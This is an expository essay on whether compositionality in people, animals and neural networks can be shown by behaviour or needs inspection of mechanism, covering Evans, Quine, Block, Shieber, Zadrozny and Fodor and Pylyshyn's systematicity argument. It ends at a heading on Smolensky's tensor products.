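# Compositionality in minds and machines: can behaviour establish it, or must the mechanism be inspected?

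## What it means for a system to be compositional

A system is compositional if what a complex whole means, or does, depends only on its parts and how they are combined. Sentences are the standard example. An English speaker who has never met the sentence "the octopus bought an accordion" understands it because the words and the pattern are familiar. Philosophers and linguists worked out the idea for languages, and cognitive scientists then applied it to thought, on the view that people build complicated thoughts out of simpler ones. Researchers now also look for compositionality in animals that string calls together and in artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models. "Compositional" can describe a language, a pattern of behaviour, or the inner workings that produce the behaviour, and evidence that one of these is compositional is not automatically evidence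 that the others are.

### The principle and its formula

The principle of compositionality, as people usually state it, is that two things fix what a complex expression means: what its parts mean, and how those parts combine. The second half of that matters. The medieval logician John Buridan held that a complex expression signifies the sum of what its (non-logical) terms signify. The philosophers Pagin and Westerståhl, in *Compositionality I*, explain why a sum will not do: "All A's are B's" and "All B's are A's" have the same parts and mean different things. They write the principle, in nearly this notation, as

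μ(α(e₁, …, eₙ)) = rα(μ(e₁), …, μ(eₙ))

Here e₁ to eₙ are the parts, which may be words or phrases, and α (alpha) is a rule of grammar that combines them into a longer expression. The function μ (mu) assigns meanings, so μ(e₁) is the meaning of e₁. The operation rα corresponds to the rule α and combines the meanings of the parts. The left side of the equation is the meaning of the expression that α builds, and the right side is the result of applying rα to the meanings of its parts. A language is compositional if every rule of its grammar has such an operation, so that the two sides are always equal.

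The sentence "Caesar conquered Gaul", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), can be given meanings of the kind that the German logician Gottlob Frege used. Its parts are "conquered", "Caesar" and "Gaul", and α is the rule that puts one name before the verb and the other after it. For Frege, a name stands for an object, so μ("Caesar") is the man and μ("Gaul") is the territory. A verb like "conquered" stands for a function that takes two objects, in order, and returns true or false. The operation rα applies that function to the two objects in that order, and for Caesar and Gaul the result is true. If "Cicero" replaces "Caesar", the same operation returns false. It also returns false if the names in the original sentence are swapped, because the function then takes the objects in the opposite order.

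Whether a sentence is true or false captures little of what it means. "Caesar conquered Gaul" and "Cicero is Cicero" are both true, but only the first is informative. Frege and his successors therefore also worked with richer meanings, such as the thought that a sentence expresses. The formula doesn't specify which kind of meaning to use. In most cases, it requires only that swapping a part for a synonym never changes the meaning of the whole.

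That neutrality makes the principle easy to satisfy. As Pagin and Westerståhl note, it holds trivially of a language in which every expression means the same thing. It also holds trivially of a language in which no two expressions share a meaning, since there are no synonyms to swap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Theo Janssen proved more generally in 1983 that practically any assignment of meanings can be made compositional by changing the grammar. Wlodek Zadrozny showed in 1994 that one can get the same effect by leaving the expressions alone and replacing their meanings with new ones that encode the old. So the claim that a language has a compositional description has little content unless there are independent reasons for the way the description divides sentences into parts and assigns meanings to those parts.

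### Three claims that share a name

There are at least three things a person might be claiming with the word "compositional":

- A language has a compositional description.
- A system (a speaker, an animal, a program) behaves as if it used such a description.
- The system's inner processing really does use one.

A language can have a compositional description that its speakers don't use. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a toy language from the philosopher Gareth Evans. The language has ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences of the form "a is F". One speaker might know the twenty word meanings and a single rule for combining them. Another might know a hundred separate facts, one for each sentence. Both speakers get all hundred sentences right, and the language has a compositional description either way. Russin and colleagues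 argue that compositionality explains how a speaker understands the sentences only if the speaker is using that description.

Evans thought that behaviour could still separate the two speakers if someone taught them a new word. Each speaker would be given one sentence containing an unfamiliar name, then tested on whether they understood that name with the other nine predicates. This tests compositional generalisation, which means responding correctly to new combinations of familiar parts.

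Multiplication shows the same gap without raising questions about meaning. Suppose one child has memorised the times table up to 12 × 12, and another works by repeated addition, finding 7 × 8 by adding up seven eights. Their answers agree over the whole table, so in the mathematical sense they compute the same function there, because they pair the same inputs with the same outputs. But the memoriser's entry for 7 × 8 is independent of the entry for 7 × 9, whereas the adder uses the same repeated step for both. This difference shows at 13 × 14, which the adder can work out but the memoriser has no entry for. Errors can also reveal it inside the table. A memoriser who forgets 7 × 8 can still answer 8 × 7, while a child who adds badly will make mistakes throughout the table.

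Most people who can multiply use both memory and computation. To work out 23 × 47 on paper, they recall four products of single digits and combine them by a procedure to get 1,081. A system can therefore both memorise and compute, and there is no reason to expect brains or neural networks to do only one.

### Levels of analysis

The standard vocabulary for this comes from the vision scientist David Marr (1982), who distinguished three levels at which one can understand an information-processing device and used a supermarket cash register to explain them. The computational level covers what the device computes and why. A register adds, and it should add because, for example, the order in which goods reach the cashier should not change the bill. The algorithmic level covers how the device represents the numbers and what steps turn the inputs into the output. A register might use decimal digits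 and add from the right, carrying when a column exceeds nine. The implementation level covers what physically carries out those steps, such as gears or transistors.

The levels are only loosely connected. A child adding in columns may be following the same algorithm as the register, though the two are physically very different. Several algorithms can also usually carry out the same computation, as with the two children and their times tables.

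The claim that a system behaves compositionally is about what it computes, whereas the claim that its processing is compositional is an algorithmic-level claim about its mechanism: the inner parts, states and causal steps that produce its behaviour. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) give a reason why people easily move from one claim to the other. The same formal logic can define the problem a mind has to solve or serve as a hypothesis about the steps it takes. A process that closely approximates the rules of logic would produce much the same behaviour as one that applies them, yet when someone reasons in line with the logic, it is tempting to conclude that their mind applies the rules.

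### Systematicity, productivity, competence and performance

Much of the evidence concerns two more specific properties. One is systematicity, which means that a system able to handle one combination can also handle its rearrangements. Nobody seems to understand "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued from this observation that minds must contain structured representations.

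Even in people, the extent of systematicity is less clear than the example suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether everyone who understands "within an hour" and "without a watch" also understands "within a watch". Whether a rearrangement is fair depends on which expressions belong to the same category, and someone has to decide that before running a test.

Productivity is the ability to handle an unbounded range of new and longer combinations with finite means. A speaker can extend "it's raining" to "she knows that it's raining", then to "he believes that she knows that it's raining", and no grammatical rule limits how long the series can get. A system can be systematic without being productive. For example, Evans's toy language has only a hundred sentences, so a speaker of it may be perfectly systematic but cannot be productive.

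Systematicity must also be divided into behavioural and representational kinds. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) argues that machine learning researchers often overlook this distinction. Behavioural systematicity shows in a system's outputs, while representational systematicity is a property of the inner states that produce them. A network that answers correctly about both John loving Mary and Mary loving John has shown behavioural systematicity, at least on that pair, but its inner states for the two sentences may still have no parts in common.

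Vegner and colleagues connect this division to the linguist Noam Chomsky's older distinction between competence and performance. Competence is what a system is able to do, and performance is what it does in given conditions. Most readers get lost in "the mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped", although it only repeats a construction that they handle well in "the cat the dog chased escaped". Linguists generally attribute this to limited memory rather than to the reader's grammar. A compositional machine can also make mistakes for reasons unrelated to how it combines parts. The computer scientist Pavlick (2022), in *No One Metric is Enough!*, imagines a vision system that combines colours and shapes in a fully compositional way but labels a blue circle "red circle" because its perception is poor.

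The distinction between competence and performance is necessary but easy to abuse. If any failure can be blamed on performance, no failure can count against a claim of competence. Blaming performance is reasonable when it comes with a prediction. For instance, if memory was the problem with the mouse sentence, the reader should be able to understand it with pencil and paper.

### What a neural network is

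An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by links, each with a numerical weight. The network receives its input, such as words, as lists of numbers. Each unit multiplies every signal it receives by the weight of the link, adds up the results, and converts the total into a number called its activation. This number passes to further units until the last ones produce the output. Training begins with more or less random weights. A training program feeds in an example, compares the network's output with the desired one, and uses an algorithm called backpropagation to calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the error. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process many times. For a large language model, the example is a stretch of text, the desired output is the next word or piece of a word, and the training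 text contains trillions of such pieces. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. The activations differ for every input, and researchers examine them to learn how a network represents a particular sentence. In ordinary training of this kind, nobody writes in a rule for combining subjects with verbs, so if the network has one, it developed as the weights were adjusted.

On a loose reading of the principle, any network that reads a sentence one word at a time is compositional even before training. Pavlick's example computes yₜ = f(Wₓxₜ + Wₕhₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the current word, hₜ₋₁ is the state left over from the words before it, Wₓ and Wₕ are weights, and f is a fixed function. The output yₜ is therefore a function of the words and their order, whatever the weights are. Pavlick does not find this interesting to argue about, and it shows again that the bare principle is empty. The stricter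 question is whether the network has parts that it reuses, so that whatever represents the cat in "the cat is on the mat" also represents it in "the mat is on the cat".

### The question, and two answers to it

Is success on new combinations enough to show that a person, an animal or a neural network is compositional in the stricter sense, or must someone examine the mechanism?

One answer is that behaviour can be enough if the tests are good. This is how people earned their own reputation for compositionality. Linguists did not look inside anyone's head first; they relied, much as Evans proposed, on what speakers do with sentences they have never heard. Griffiths and colleagues hold networks and people to the same empirical standards, and find that by those standards the two are now comparable, though a gap remains. Their conclusion is as much about humans as about machines. If a network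 with no built-in symbols can behave this way, then the same behaviour in people is weaker evidence than it used to be for symbols in the human mind. (They also want to know how the networks do it, so they are not advocates of behaviour alone.)

The other answer is that a claim about inner structure needs evidence from inside the system. Pavlick calls behavioural tests neither necessary nor sufficient, since a compositional system can fail them and a non-compositional one can pass. Vegner and colleagues accept a well-designed test as some evidence, but because it is very hard to be sure that a task has only one kind of solution, they want researchers to examine the representations as well. The cognitive scientists Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, agree that systematicity is "not simply a behavioral notion", but they ask for an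 explanation of why minds that can think one of a family of thoughts can always think the others. They allow that the underlying mechanism might turn out to be a plain list of sentences, so on their view inspecting it would help only as far as it contributed to that explanation.

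## Different inner structures can produce the same behaviour

Evans's toy language has only a hundred sentences, so we can write down everything each of his two speakers knows. Suppose that the name a stands for John, and that the predicate F means "is bald" and G means "is happy". The list speaker has a separate rule for each sentence. One rule is that "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald, another is that "Ga" is true if and only if John is happy, and so on. The rule speaker has only twenty-one rules, which Wright's *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (1986) sets out. Ten give the bearer of each name, and ten give the condition a thing must meet for each predicate to be true of it. The last is a rule of combination, which is that a sentence is true if and only if the bearer of its name meets the condition of its predicate. Since a stands for John and F is true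 of bald things, "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald. The other ninety-nine results follow in the same way.

The two speakers' answers agree, so this is a case of underdetermination, in which the evidence fits two or more incompatible explanations. A third speaker might use sixteen rules for five of the names and fifty stored sentences for the other five, and would also give the same answers.

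### Quine's challenge

Around 1970 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine asked what could make it true that a speaker uses one set of rules rather than another that gives the same results. Johnson and Lepore, in *Knowledge and Semantic Competence*, explain that the problem is general because any language with one finite grammar has infinitely many that produce the same sentences with the same meanings. Quine distinguished between rules that merely fit a person's behaviour and rules that guide it. An adult who learned English by memorising a grammar book would be guided by the rules in that book. A native speaker's behaviour fits those rules too, but it fits every equivalent set just as well.

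Asking native speakers which rules they follow is not much help. Most can tell that "John doubted that any senators were drunk" is good English and that "John believed that any senators were drunk" is not, but they can't state the principle behind the difference. Quine therefore demanded that any claim about which rules guide a speaker be connected to how the speaker is disposed to behave in observable circumstances.

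This can be read as asking how there could ever be evidence for one set of rules over its equivalents, or whether there actually is any. Johnson and Lepore think the second question is harder to answer and closer to Quine's concerns. They imagine a world in which people under hypnosis immediately write down a particular grammar. This example shows how such evidence might exist, but it doesn't help anyone studying actual speakers.

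In 1968, Fodor proposed inferring mechanism from behaviour by building a machine that simulates the behaviour as well as possible, then concluding that the organism works the same way. Johnson and Lepore point out that people have so far produced only a finite amount of behaviour, which infinitely many processes would reproduce. We therefore need a further standard for choosing the best simulation, and finding one is about as hard as explaining in general what makes one theory better than another.

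### Evans's reply

Evans answered in 1981 that the two speakers differ in ways an investigator could detect. He did not think the rule speaker believes the rules in the ordinary sense. Someone who believes that a substance is poisonous can use the belief in many ways, such as avoiding the substance, warning their family, or taking a little every day to build up resistance. A rat that was once made sick by a food just avoids it. Evans thought a speaker's grasp of the rule that "a" stands for John is more like the rat's aversion, because the speaker can use it only to understand sentences that contain "a". He called this grasp tacit knowledge and identified it with a disposition, by which he meant a real state of the speaker that causes the behaviour.

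On this account, the list speaker has a hundred such states, one for each sentence, and the rule speaker has twenty, one for each word. Two of the rule speaker's states help to cause the understanding of any given sentence, and each state is used in understanding ten sentences. This difference should show in how the speakers learn and forget.

In Evans's new-word test, one lesson on "Fk", where k is a new name, teaches the rule speaker nine more sentences, while the list speaker needs nine more lessons to learn them. The two can also forget differently. If the rule speaker forgets the name a, all ten sentences containing it are lost, and forgetting the predicate F as well removes another nine, because "Fa" has already gone. The list speaker's losses need not follow this pattern. If ten of the hundred entries vanished at random, the chance that all ten would share a name or a predicate is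 about one in 870 billion.

The two speakers also respond differently to correction. If both have learned the wrong bearer for the name a, and someone corrects them on "Fa" alone, the rule speaker will reinterpret the nine other sentences about a, while the list speaker will change only the entry for "Fa" and leave the others wrong.

Evans also cited speakers' perception of structure within sentences as evidence, and he expected a full account of the brain processes behind comprehension to settle the matter.

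### Common causes, and Wright's doubts

Patterns of learning and loss can mislead, however. Johnson and Lepore credit the philosopher Martin Davies with a thought experiment making this point, and a similar case is easy to construct. A list speaker could have a brain mechanism that runs only during learning. Given one sentence with a new name, the mechanism works out the other nine and stores all ten as separate entries. If the entries for each name also lie close together in the brain, a small injury could remove all ten. This speaker would learn and forget as Evans's rule speaker does. Yet when understanding "Fa", the speaker would use an entry that plays no part in understanding "Ga".

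Davies's own account of tacit knowledge excludes this speaker. It requires the causal steps in a speaker to mirror the steps by which a theory derives the meanings of sentences. If the theory uses the rule for a in ten derivations, a single state must be a common cause of the speaker's understanding in all ten cases. It is not enough for the ten abilities to be located in the same area of the brain, because that explains only why they disappear together. The imagined speaker does use shared parts while learning, and so is compositional when acquiring sentences but not when understanding them.

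Wright's most important doubt about Evans's proposal is that the evidence doesn't require rules about the meanings of words. Someone could keep the hundred rules for whole sentences and add that a single brain state plays a part in understanding every sentence that contains the name a. This theory predicts the same patterns of learning and loss, without the claim that the speaker has the information that a stands for John. This is a good objection to Evans, who wanted a reason to prefer the twenty-one rules. But the amended theory still includes a state common to the ten sentences that contain a, so the speaker reuses parts on either theory.

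Wright also noticed that the rule speaker has twenty-one rules but, on Evans's account, only twenty states. Anyone with the right dispositions for the names and the predicates already understands how to combine them, so no state is left for the rule of combination to describe. Yet without that rule the theory cannot derive the meaning of any sentence. Davies's condition suggests looking for a further factor common to all hundred sentences. If a patient could still point to John on hearing "a" and pick out bald people on hearing "F", but could not understand "Fa", that would be evidence that such a factor exists and can fail on its own.

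Wright still objects that Evans defines grasping a name by what the speaker does with predicates already understood, and grasping a predicate by what the speaker does with names. He accepts that people ordinarily think of understanding a word this way, but he wants a description of a disposition to be more informative.

He preferred to treat the rules as a design for an information-processing system. To explain how pigeons find their way home, one would first work out a program that could guide a device home using information from its surroundings, and then ask whether the pigeon's nervous system embodies that program. This approach gives no reason to expect a separate brain state for each rule. If the states for several rules overlap, an injury might slightly weaken a speaker's grasp of many words instead of removing one word. A speaker who did use word rules could then fail Evans's test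 of loss.

### Richer behaviour, or evidence of mechanism?

Russin and colleagues describe two ways to tell Evans's speakers apart. An investigator could examine their internal states or look at a wider class of behaviour, such as what they do with a new name. They add that machine learning researchers now use much the same behavioural approach to test networks. On this description, Evans's evidence from learning is behavioural. The two speakers behave alike if "behaviour" covers only their answers to the original hundred sentences, but not if it includes how they respond to teaching. Evans has therefore met Quine's demand using behavioural evidence alone.

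But the conclusion is about mechanism. Wright connects facts about learning and loss to mechanism when he criticises Evans for treating brain science as the final authority. He argues that these facts would themselves determine which theory of the brain's processes to accept. Someone who found twenty distinct states in a speaker's brain would still have to use the patterns of learning and loss to find out whether those states were responsible for understanding the words.

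The loss of a name is harder to classify as behavioural or internal evidence. When a speaker forgets a name through lack of practice, an observer sees only behaviour. An injury that removes the name changes the mechanism, but the observer still sees only the effect on behaviour. What the observer can infer then depends on assumptions about what the injury affected, as the case of the neighbouring entries shows. Studies of brain damage and experiments that disable parts of a neural network rely on this kind of inference, so evidence from inside a system can also fit more than one explanation.

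### Block's talking list

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that holds conversations by looking up its replies in a very long list. The setting is the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Programmers write down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. The list is finite because people can type only so much in an hour. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge responds, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and it continues in this way until the hour is up.

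Block argued against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types. His machine has that capacity for an hour, yet he gives it "the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers thought of every clever remark it makes. He compares it to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The machine is a lookup table that pairs each whole input with an output and makes no use of shared parts. Block was not writing about compositionality, but if his machine can pass a conversation test, then passing does not logically imply that a system builds its sentences from reusable parts.

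A lookup table could also imitate the timing of human replies. A person takes longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so a machine that answered both immediately would arouse suspicion. But McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, notes that the programmers could store a delay with every character.

An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block estimates that if there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, and an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that his opponents are defining intelligence, and a definition fails if there is any possible counterexample, however impractical. He adds that matter might be infinitely divisible, in which case the tapes could fit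 inside a human head.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts that a machine could in principle pass the Turing test by looking up its replies in a list of every possible conversation, but he argues that the universe could not store a long enough list. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) imagines a universe that stores one bit in every smallest physically meaningful volume of space. Its capacity is 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. The list grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, so this universe could cover only conversations of up to about log₂(10²⁰⁰), or roughly 670, bits. At about five bits per English word, that is some 140 words, or less than a minute of talk. If the capacity were 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times larger, the limit would rise to only about 800 words. Infinitely divisible matter would not help, because current physics limits the information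 in a region by its surface area, whatever the region contains. *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber 2014) also accounts for communication time, and his blog post *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) puts the resulting limit at a few seconds.

A machine with an incomplete list could still pass if nobody asked about anything outside it. Shieber puts a limit on how likely this is when the tester draws conversations at random from all the possible ones. If a machine can handle less than half of all conversations, the probability that it does well on at least three quarters of k random ones is below e^(−k/16), which is about one in 500 for a hundred conversations and about one in 10²⁷ for a thousand. If the tester instead keeps to topics that the programmers prepared for, a good score is little evidence of how the machine would handle the rest.

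Together, these replies rule out the pure list as an explanation of long, unrestricted conversation. They are much weaker for small languages. Evans's language needs only a hundred entries, and a language with a thousand names and a thousand predicates needs a million, which any laptop can hold. Size is no obstacle to a list in such cases, so the argument against one has to rest on evidence about learning or on the machine's failures with items that are new to it.

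Ruling out the pure list also doesn't establish that a system is compositional. Block suggests a hybrid that combines a modest number of stored conversations with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a 1966 program that picked replies by looking for words such as "father". He thinks such a machine might do as well as most people, who get bored and wander off the point during long tests. Shieber's calculation shows that a system that passes must compress its knowledge somehow, but not that the compressed parts are words with meanings or that a rule combines them.

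Another objection appeals to productivity. If we set aside limits such as death and forgetting, people can presumably go on understanding new sentences for ever, which the list cannot do. Block "cheerfully" concedes this. He replies that setting those limits aside means separating the mechanisms of language from memory, motivation and the rest, and a theory that does this is already about what goes on inside. A purely behavioural definition therefore can't rely on the distinction between competence and performance.

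McDermott raises another objection to Block's example. He imagines that cognitive scientists one day write a program that models a human mind. An automatic procedure could convert it into a giant table that gives the same replies, without anyone having to think up the conversations. McDermott argues that anyone who credits the original program with mental states should also credit the table with them, since the table is only an optimised version of the program. He may be right about intelligence, but the argument is less persuasive about compositional processing, because the conversion removes the shared parts that the original program used. The table's history would explain why its replies fit together so well, but the machine would still look up each reply whole.

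### Compositional descriptions are always available

It is tempting to think that one could at least rule out compositionality by showing that no compositional description fits what a system does. The 1994 theorem about re-encoding meanings, from Zadrozny's *From compositional to systematic semantics* (1994), rules this out unless one restricts the description. Let m assign any meanings whatever to the expressions of a language. There is always a second assignment, μ, such that

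μ(s.t) = μ(s)(μ(t)) and μ(s)(s) = m(s)

Here s.t is the expression made by joining s and t. The left-hand equation makes μ compositional, because the new meaning of s is a function that maps the new meaning of t to the new meaning of the whole. The right-hand equation says that applying the new meaning of s to the expression s itself gives back the original meaning of s.

Zadrozny makes each new meaning a table. The phrase "high seas" means the open sea, so "high" doesn't contribute what it does in "high wall". Zadrozny gives "high" a table in which the entry for "wall" leads to the meaning of "high wall" and the entry for "seas" leads to the meaning of "high seas". (He uses a version of set theory in which sets can contain themselves, because an expression's table may need an entry for the expression itself.) In Evans's language, this method gives each predicate a table with an entry for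 each of the ten names, and the resulting hundred entries are the list speaker's hundred rules in a different format.

Restricting the operations that combine the new meanings helps, but requiring the meanings to be computable does not, since they are computable whenever the original meanings are. For example, suppose we build numerals by adding a digit at the right-hand end. The value of the whole is then ten times the value of the earlier part plus the new digit, so 74 followed by 5 is 10 × 74 + 5. If we instead add each digit at the left, the 7 contributes 70 in "75" but 700 in "745", so its contribution depends on how many digits follow. Zadrozny proves that no polynomial in the values of the two parts gives the right answer for every numeral built this way. So if we allow only polynomials, only the first method has a compositional semantics.

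The restriction also makes the claim testable. If the rule has to be a polynomial of degree one, three examples determine it, and every further numeral tests it. Without a limit on the degree, we could find a polynomial to fit any finite set of examples. Similarly, the claim that a mind or network combines parts by some rule predicts nothing until we specify what sort of rule and parts.

Several critics considered Zadrozny's construction illegitimate. Theo Janssen and Dag Westerståhl objected that it gives different new meanings to expressions that mean the same. But with numerals it has to. "05" and "5" have the same value, yet putting a 7 in front yields 705 in one case and 75 in the other, so no compositional assignment can give them the same meaning and still get both results right. Lappin and Zadrozny make this reply in general terms in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic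 Representation of Meaning*, and prove that a version of the construction does give identical meanings to expressions that are interchangeable everywhere. Preserving sameness of meaning in a looser, intuitive sense is a further requirement that the usual principle of compositionality doesn't contain.

Kazmi and Pelletier object that the new meanings are not meanings at all, and that one might as well let every expression mean itself. Lappin and Zadrozny reply that one can recover the original meaning from each table, whereas an expression that means itself carries no information about what it originally meant. This reply defends the mathematics, but the objection is reasonable if the aim is to explain how someone understands a sentence, because the table for "high" already includes the meaning of every phrase that begins with it.

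Lappin and Zadrozny also argue that a theory of meaning can be systematic without being compositional. It can derive a set of possible readings for an ambiguous sentence from the sentence's parts, without treating any one reading as the value of a function.

Zadrozny later points out, in *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality* (2000), that one could even assign meanings to letters so that every sentence's meaning was a function of its letters' meanings. He proposes calling a semantics compositional only if it is the simplest one that obeys the principle. For Evans's language, this would presumably favour the twenty-one rules over tables with a hundred entries. But this would not show that a given speaker uses the rules, since the list speaker knows the same language.

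## Why compositional behaviour is thought to need structured representations

Evans's two speakers differ in how they store a language. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Evans made a stronger claim, about thought. According to his Generality Constraint, anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G must also be able to think that b is F and that a is G. If you can think that Ann is tall and that Ben is hungry, you can think that Ben is tall, even if you have never had a reason to. The constraint covers only combinations that make sense, which excludes "Tuesday is hungry".

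Evans meant this as a condition on what counts as a thought. If a creature reacted to Ann's being tall but could not make sense of Ben's being tall, we would have little reason to say that it was thinking about Ann, and thinking that she was tall, rather than reacting to the situation as a whole. Evans described the structure of thoughts in terms of abilities, which does not require symbols in the head. Someone uses one ability in every thought about Ann and another in every thought about something's being tall.

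The philosopher Elisabeth Camp (2009), in *Putting Thoughts to Work*, denies that recombination is enough to give a creature concepts. Imagine a bird that can register a hawk or a snake, at the nest or at the pond, in all four combinations, but only while it is looking at the scene. It recombines perfectly, yet it can't consider a snake at the nest when no snake is there. Camp would say that it lacks concepts, because a thinker with concepts can have many of the recombined thoughts when the things they concern are absent. (She asks for many of them, not all, which is also weaker than what Evans asked for.)

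Quilty-Dunn rejects this extra condition and holds that concepts are representations of a certain sort, whatever their owner can do with them. On that view the bird might have concepts, but we would have to examine its representations to find out. Philosophers also disagree about how strong the original constraint should be. *The generality of particular thought* (2010) raises objections to two arguments for Evans's version and defends a weaker one. Carruthers (2012), in *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, argues that the well-motivated versions of the constraint support the view that invertebrates have concepts.

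### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued from a similar pattern to a conclusion about what is in the head. Their target was connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with neural networks. Their argument has four premises:

1. Thought is systematic: a mind that can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
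3. The explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts, and that each part means the same in both.
4. Connectionist networks have no representations made of parts in this way.

They concluded that the mind, at the level of thoughts, is not a connectionist network.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's evidence that thought is systematic comes mostly from language. A tourist with a phrase book can learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without learning to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but a native speaker who can say one can always say the other. If understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, a person who understands both sentences must be able to have both thoughts. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected animals to be systematic too. If animals were not, it would be common to find one that could learn to choose a picture of a square larger than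 a triangle but could not learn to choose a picture of a triangle larger than a square. They accepted that this was an empirical matter, but they were "prepared to bet" that such gaps are not common. They allowed for exceptions where a stimulus is especially important to the animal, such as the shape of a predator.

They called a mind "punctate" if its abilities are unconnected, such as one that can think seventy-four unrelated thoughts and no others. They thought a theory that allowed for punctate minds would be badly wrong even if it correctly described every mind that exists.

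They base their explanation on grammar. If English allows any sentence made of a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase, then the noun phrases "John" and "the girl" and the verb "loves" give four sentences, including "John loves John". If sentences had no parts, understanding "John loves the girl" would help someone understand "the girl loves John" no more than understanding "rabbit" helps them understand "tree". The parts must also keep their meanings from one sentence to another. The idiom "kicked the bucket" is unsystematic because knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean doesn't help anyone understand it.

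The claim about networks depends on how modellers represented things in the 1980s. One proposal represented the thought that John loves the girl by switching on three features, which we can label "John-as-lover", "loves" and "the-girl-as-loved". Despite its label, "John-as-lover" is a single feature with no parts. It is no more closely related to "John-as-loved" than to "has a handle", so a network could have "John-as-lover" and lack "John-as-loved". Reasoning raises the same difficulty. A network might learn to move from a unit for "A and B" to a unit for "A" because the two were often active together, but this would not teach it to move from "C and D" to "C". A symbol system applies one rule to both cases, because the rule depends on the form of the expression.

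Fodor and Pylyshyn also argued from productivity. Giving a computer more memory does not change its program, but adding units to a network changes the network itself. They therefore thought that a network could not have a fixed competence that more memory would merely help it to use. They did not rest their case on this argument, because connectionists could deny that human abilities are unbounded even in principle, whereas they thought nobody could plausibly deny that those abilities are systematic.

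The premise about explanation is the least secure. Fodor and Pylyshyn supported it partly by saying that there seemed to be no other explanation, and the strength of that argument depends on how thoroughly people have looked for one.

### The dilemma for networks

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically, since any computer, including one that manipulates symbols, can be built out of network units. In *Systematicity redux*, McLaughlin (2009) presents the resulting challenge to connectionists as a dilemma. If they cannot explain systematicity, their theory of the mind is inadequate. If they explain it by having a network implement a language of thought, meaning a system of sentence-like symbols in the head, they have only described how the brain might run such a system and have not offered an alternative to the language of thought hypothesis.

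Much then depends on what counts as implementing a language of thought. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* distinguishes this from implementing a particular symbol system that a theorist already had in mind. A network could match no existing symbolic theory and still have its own sentence-like symbols, and the paper argues that some of the most interesting connectionist models are like this. This makes the dilemma harder to escape, but it also makes it less fair to say that such a network "merely" implements a language of thought, since a new language of thought would be a discovery about thinking.

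The philosopher David Chalmers objected in 1993 that the argument proves too much. As Russin and colleagues explain his point, Fodor and Pylyshyn's reasons for expecting networks to be unsystematic rest on basic features that all networks share, including those that implement symbol systems. The argument would therefore show that even these networks are unsystematic, which everyone agrees is false.

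### Behaving systematically and explaining systematicity

Chalmers's objection has less force if the argument is not about what networks can do. Goodale and Mascarenhas read the argument as a demand for an explanation of why punctate minds don't exist. They imagine a population of minds whose language has exactly four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, where R could mean "loves". Suppose that every one of these minds has all four sentences. A list is probably the simplest way to store so small a language, but it doesn't explain why every mind has all four, because a list of three would work just as well.

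A mind could have at least one of the four sentences in fifteen ways, and a theory on which minds store whole sentences permits all fifteen. If minds instead combine a, b and R freely, only three are possible. A mind with R and a but not b can form only aRa, a mind with R and b but not a can form only bRb, and a mind with all three symbols can form all four sentences. So if investigators examined many minds and never found one with exactly two or three of the sentences, only the free-combination theory, of the two, would have predicted this.

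However, a list of stored sentences can also be complete because of how it was learned. The speaker described earlier has a brain that works out the missing sentences during learning and stores each one whole. Minds like that would always end up with all four sentences, although they use parts only in learning. A pattern across many minds can therefore be good evidence that they use parts at some stage, without showing whether they do so only in learning or also afterwards.

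Russin and colleagues divide the argument differently. They treat the claim that networks will fail to be systematic as a prediction that behaviour can refute, and they think modern networks have plausibly refuted it. Goodale and Mascarenhas also dispute this, based on their own experiments with one such network. Russin and colleagues think that only a study of a successful network's internal workings can show whether it implements a symbol system. Fodor and Pylyshyn were entitled to say that it could, but not that it must. Defining a symbol system as anything that generalises in the right way would make the stronger claim true, but then it would be circular to say that people generalise because they have symbols.

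Goodale and Mascarenhas seem to be right about the history. Fodor and Pylyshyn said openly that networks could implement symbol systems, so good behaviour from a network cannot by itself have been what they thought impossible. Russin and colleagues acknowledge that the two halves of the dilemma could be read as a single objection about explanation, but their division is still useful because it identifies something testable. The regularity of the behaviour also matters. A single trained network may be systematic by luck. But if networks with different starting weights all become systematic after enough training on ordinary text, the absence of punctate networks needs an explanation, just as the absence of punctate minds does. That explanation might lie in the training rather than in anything the architecture guarantees, and it isn't obvious why that would make it a worse explanation.

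### Smolensky's tensor products

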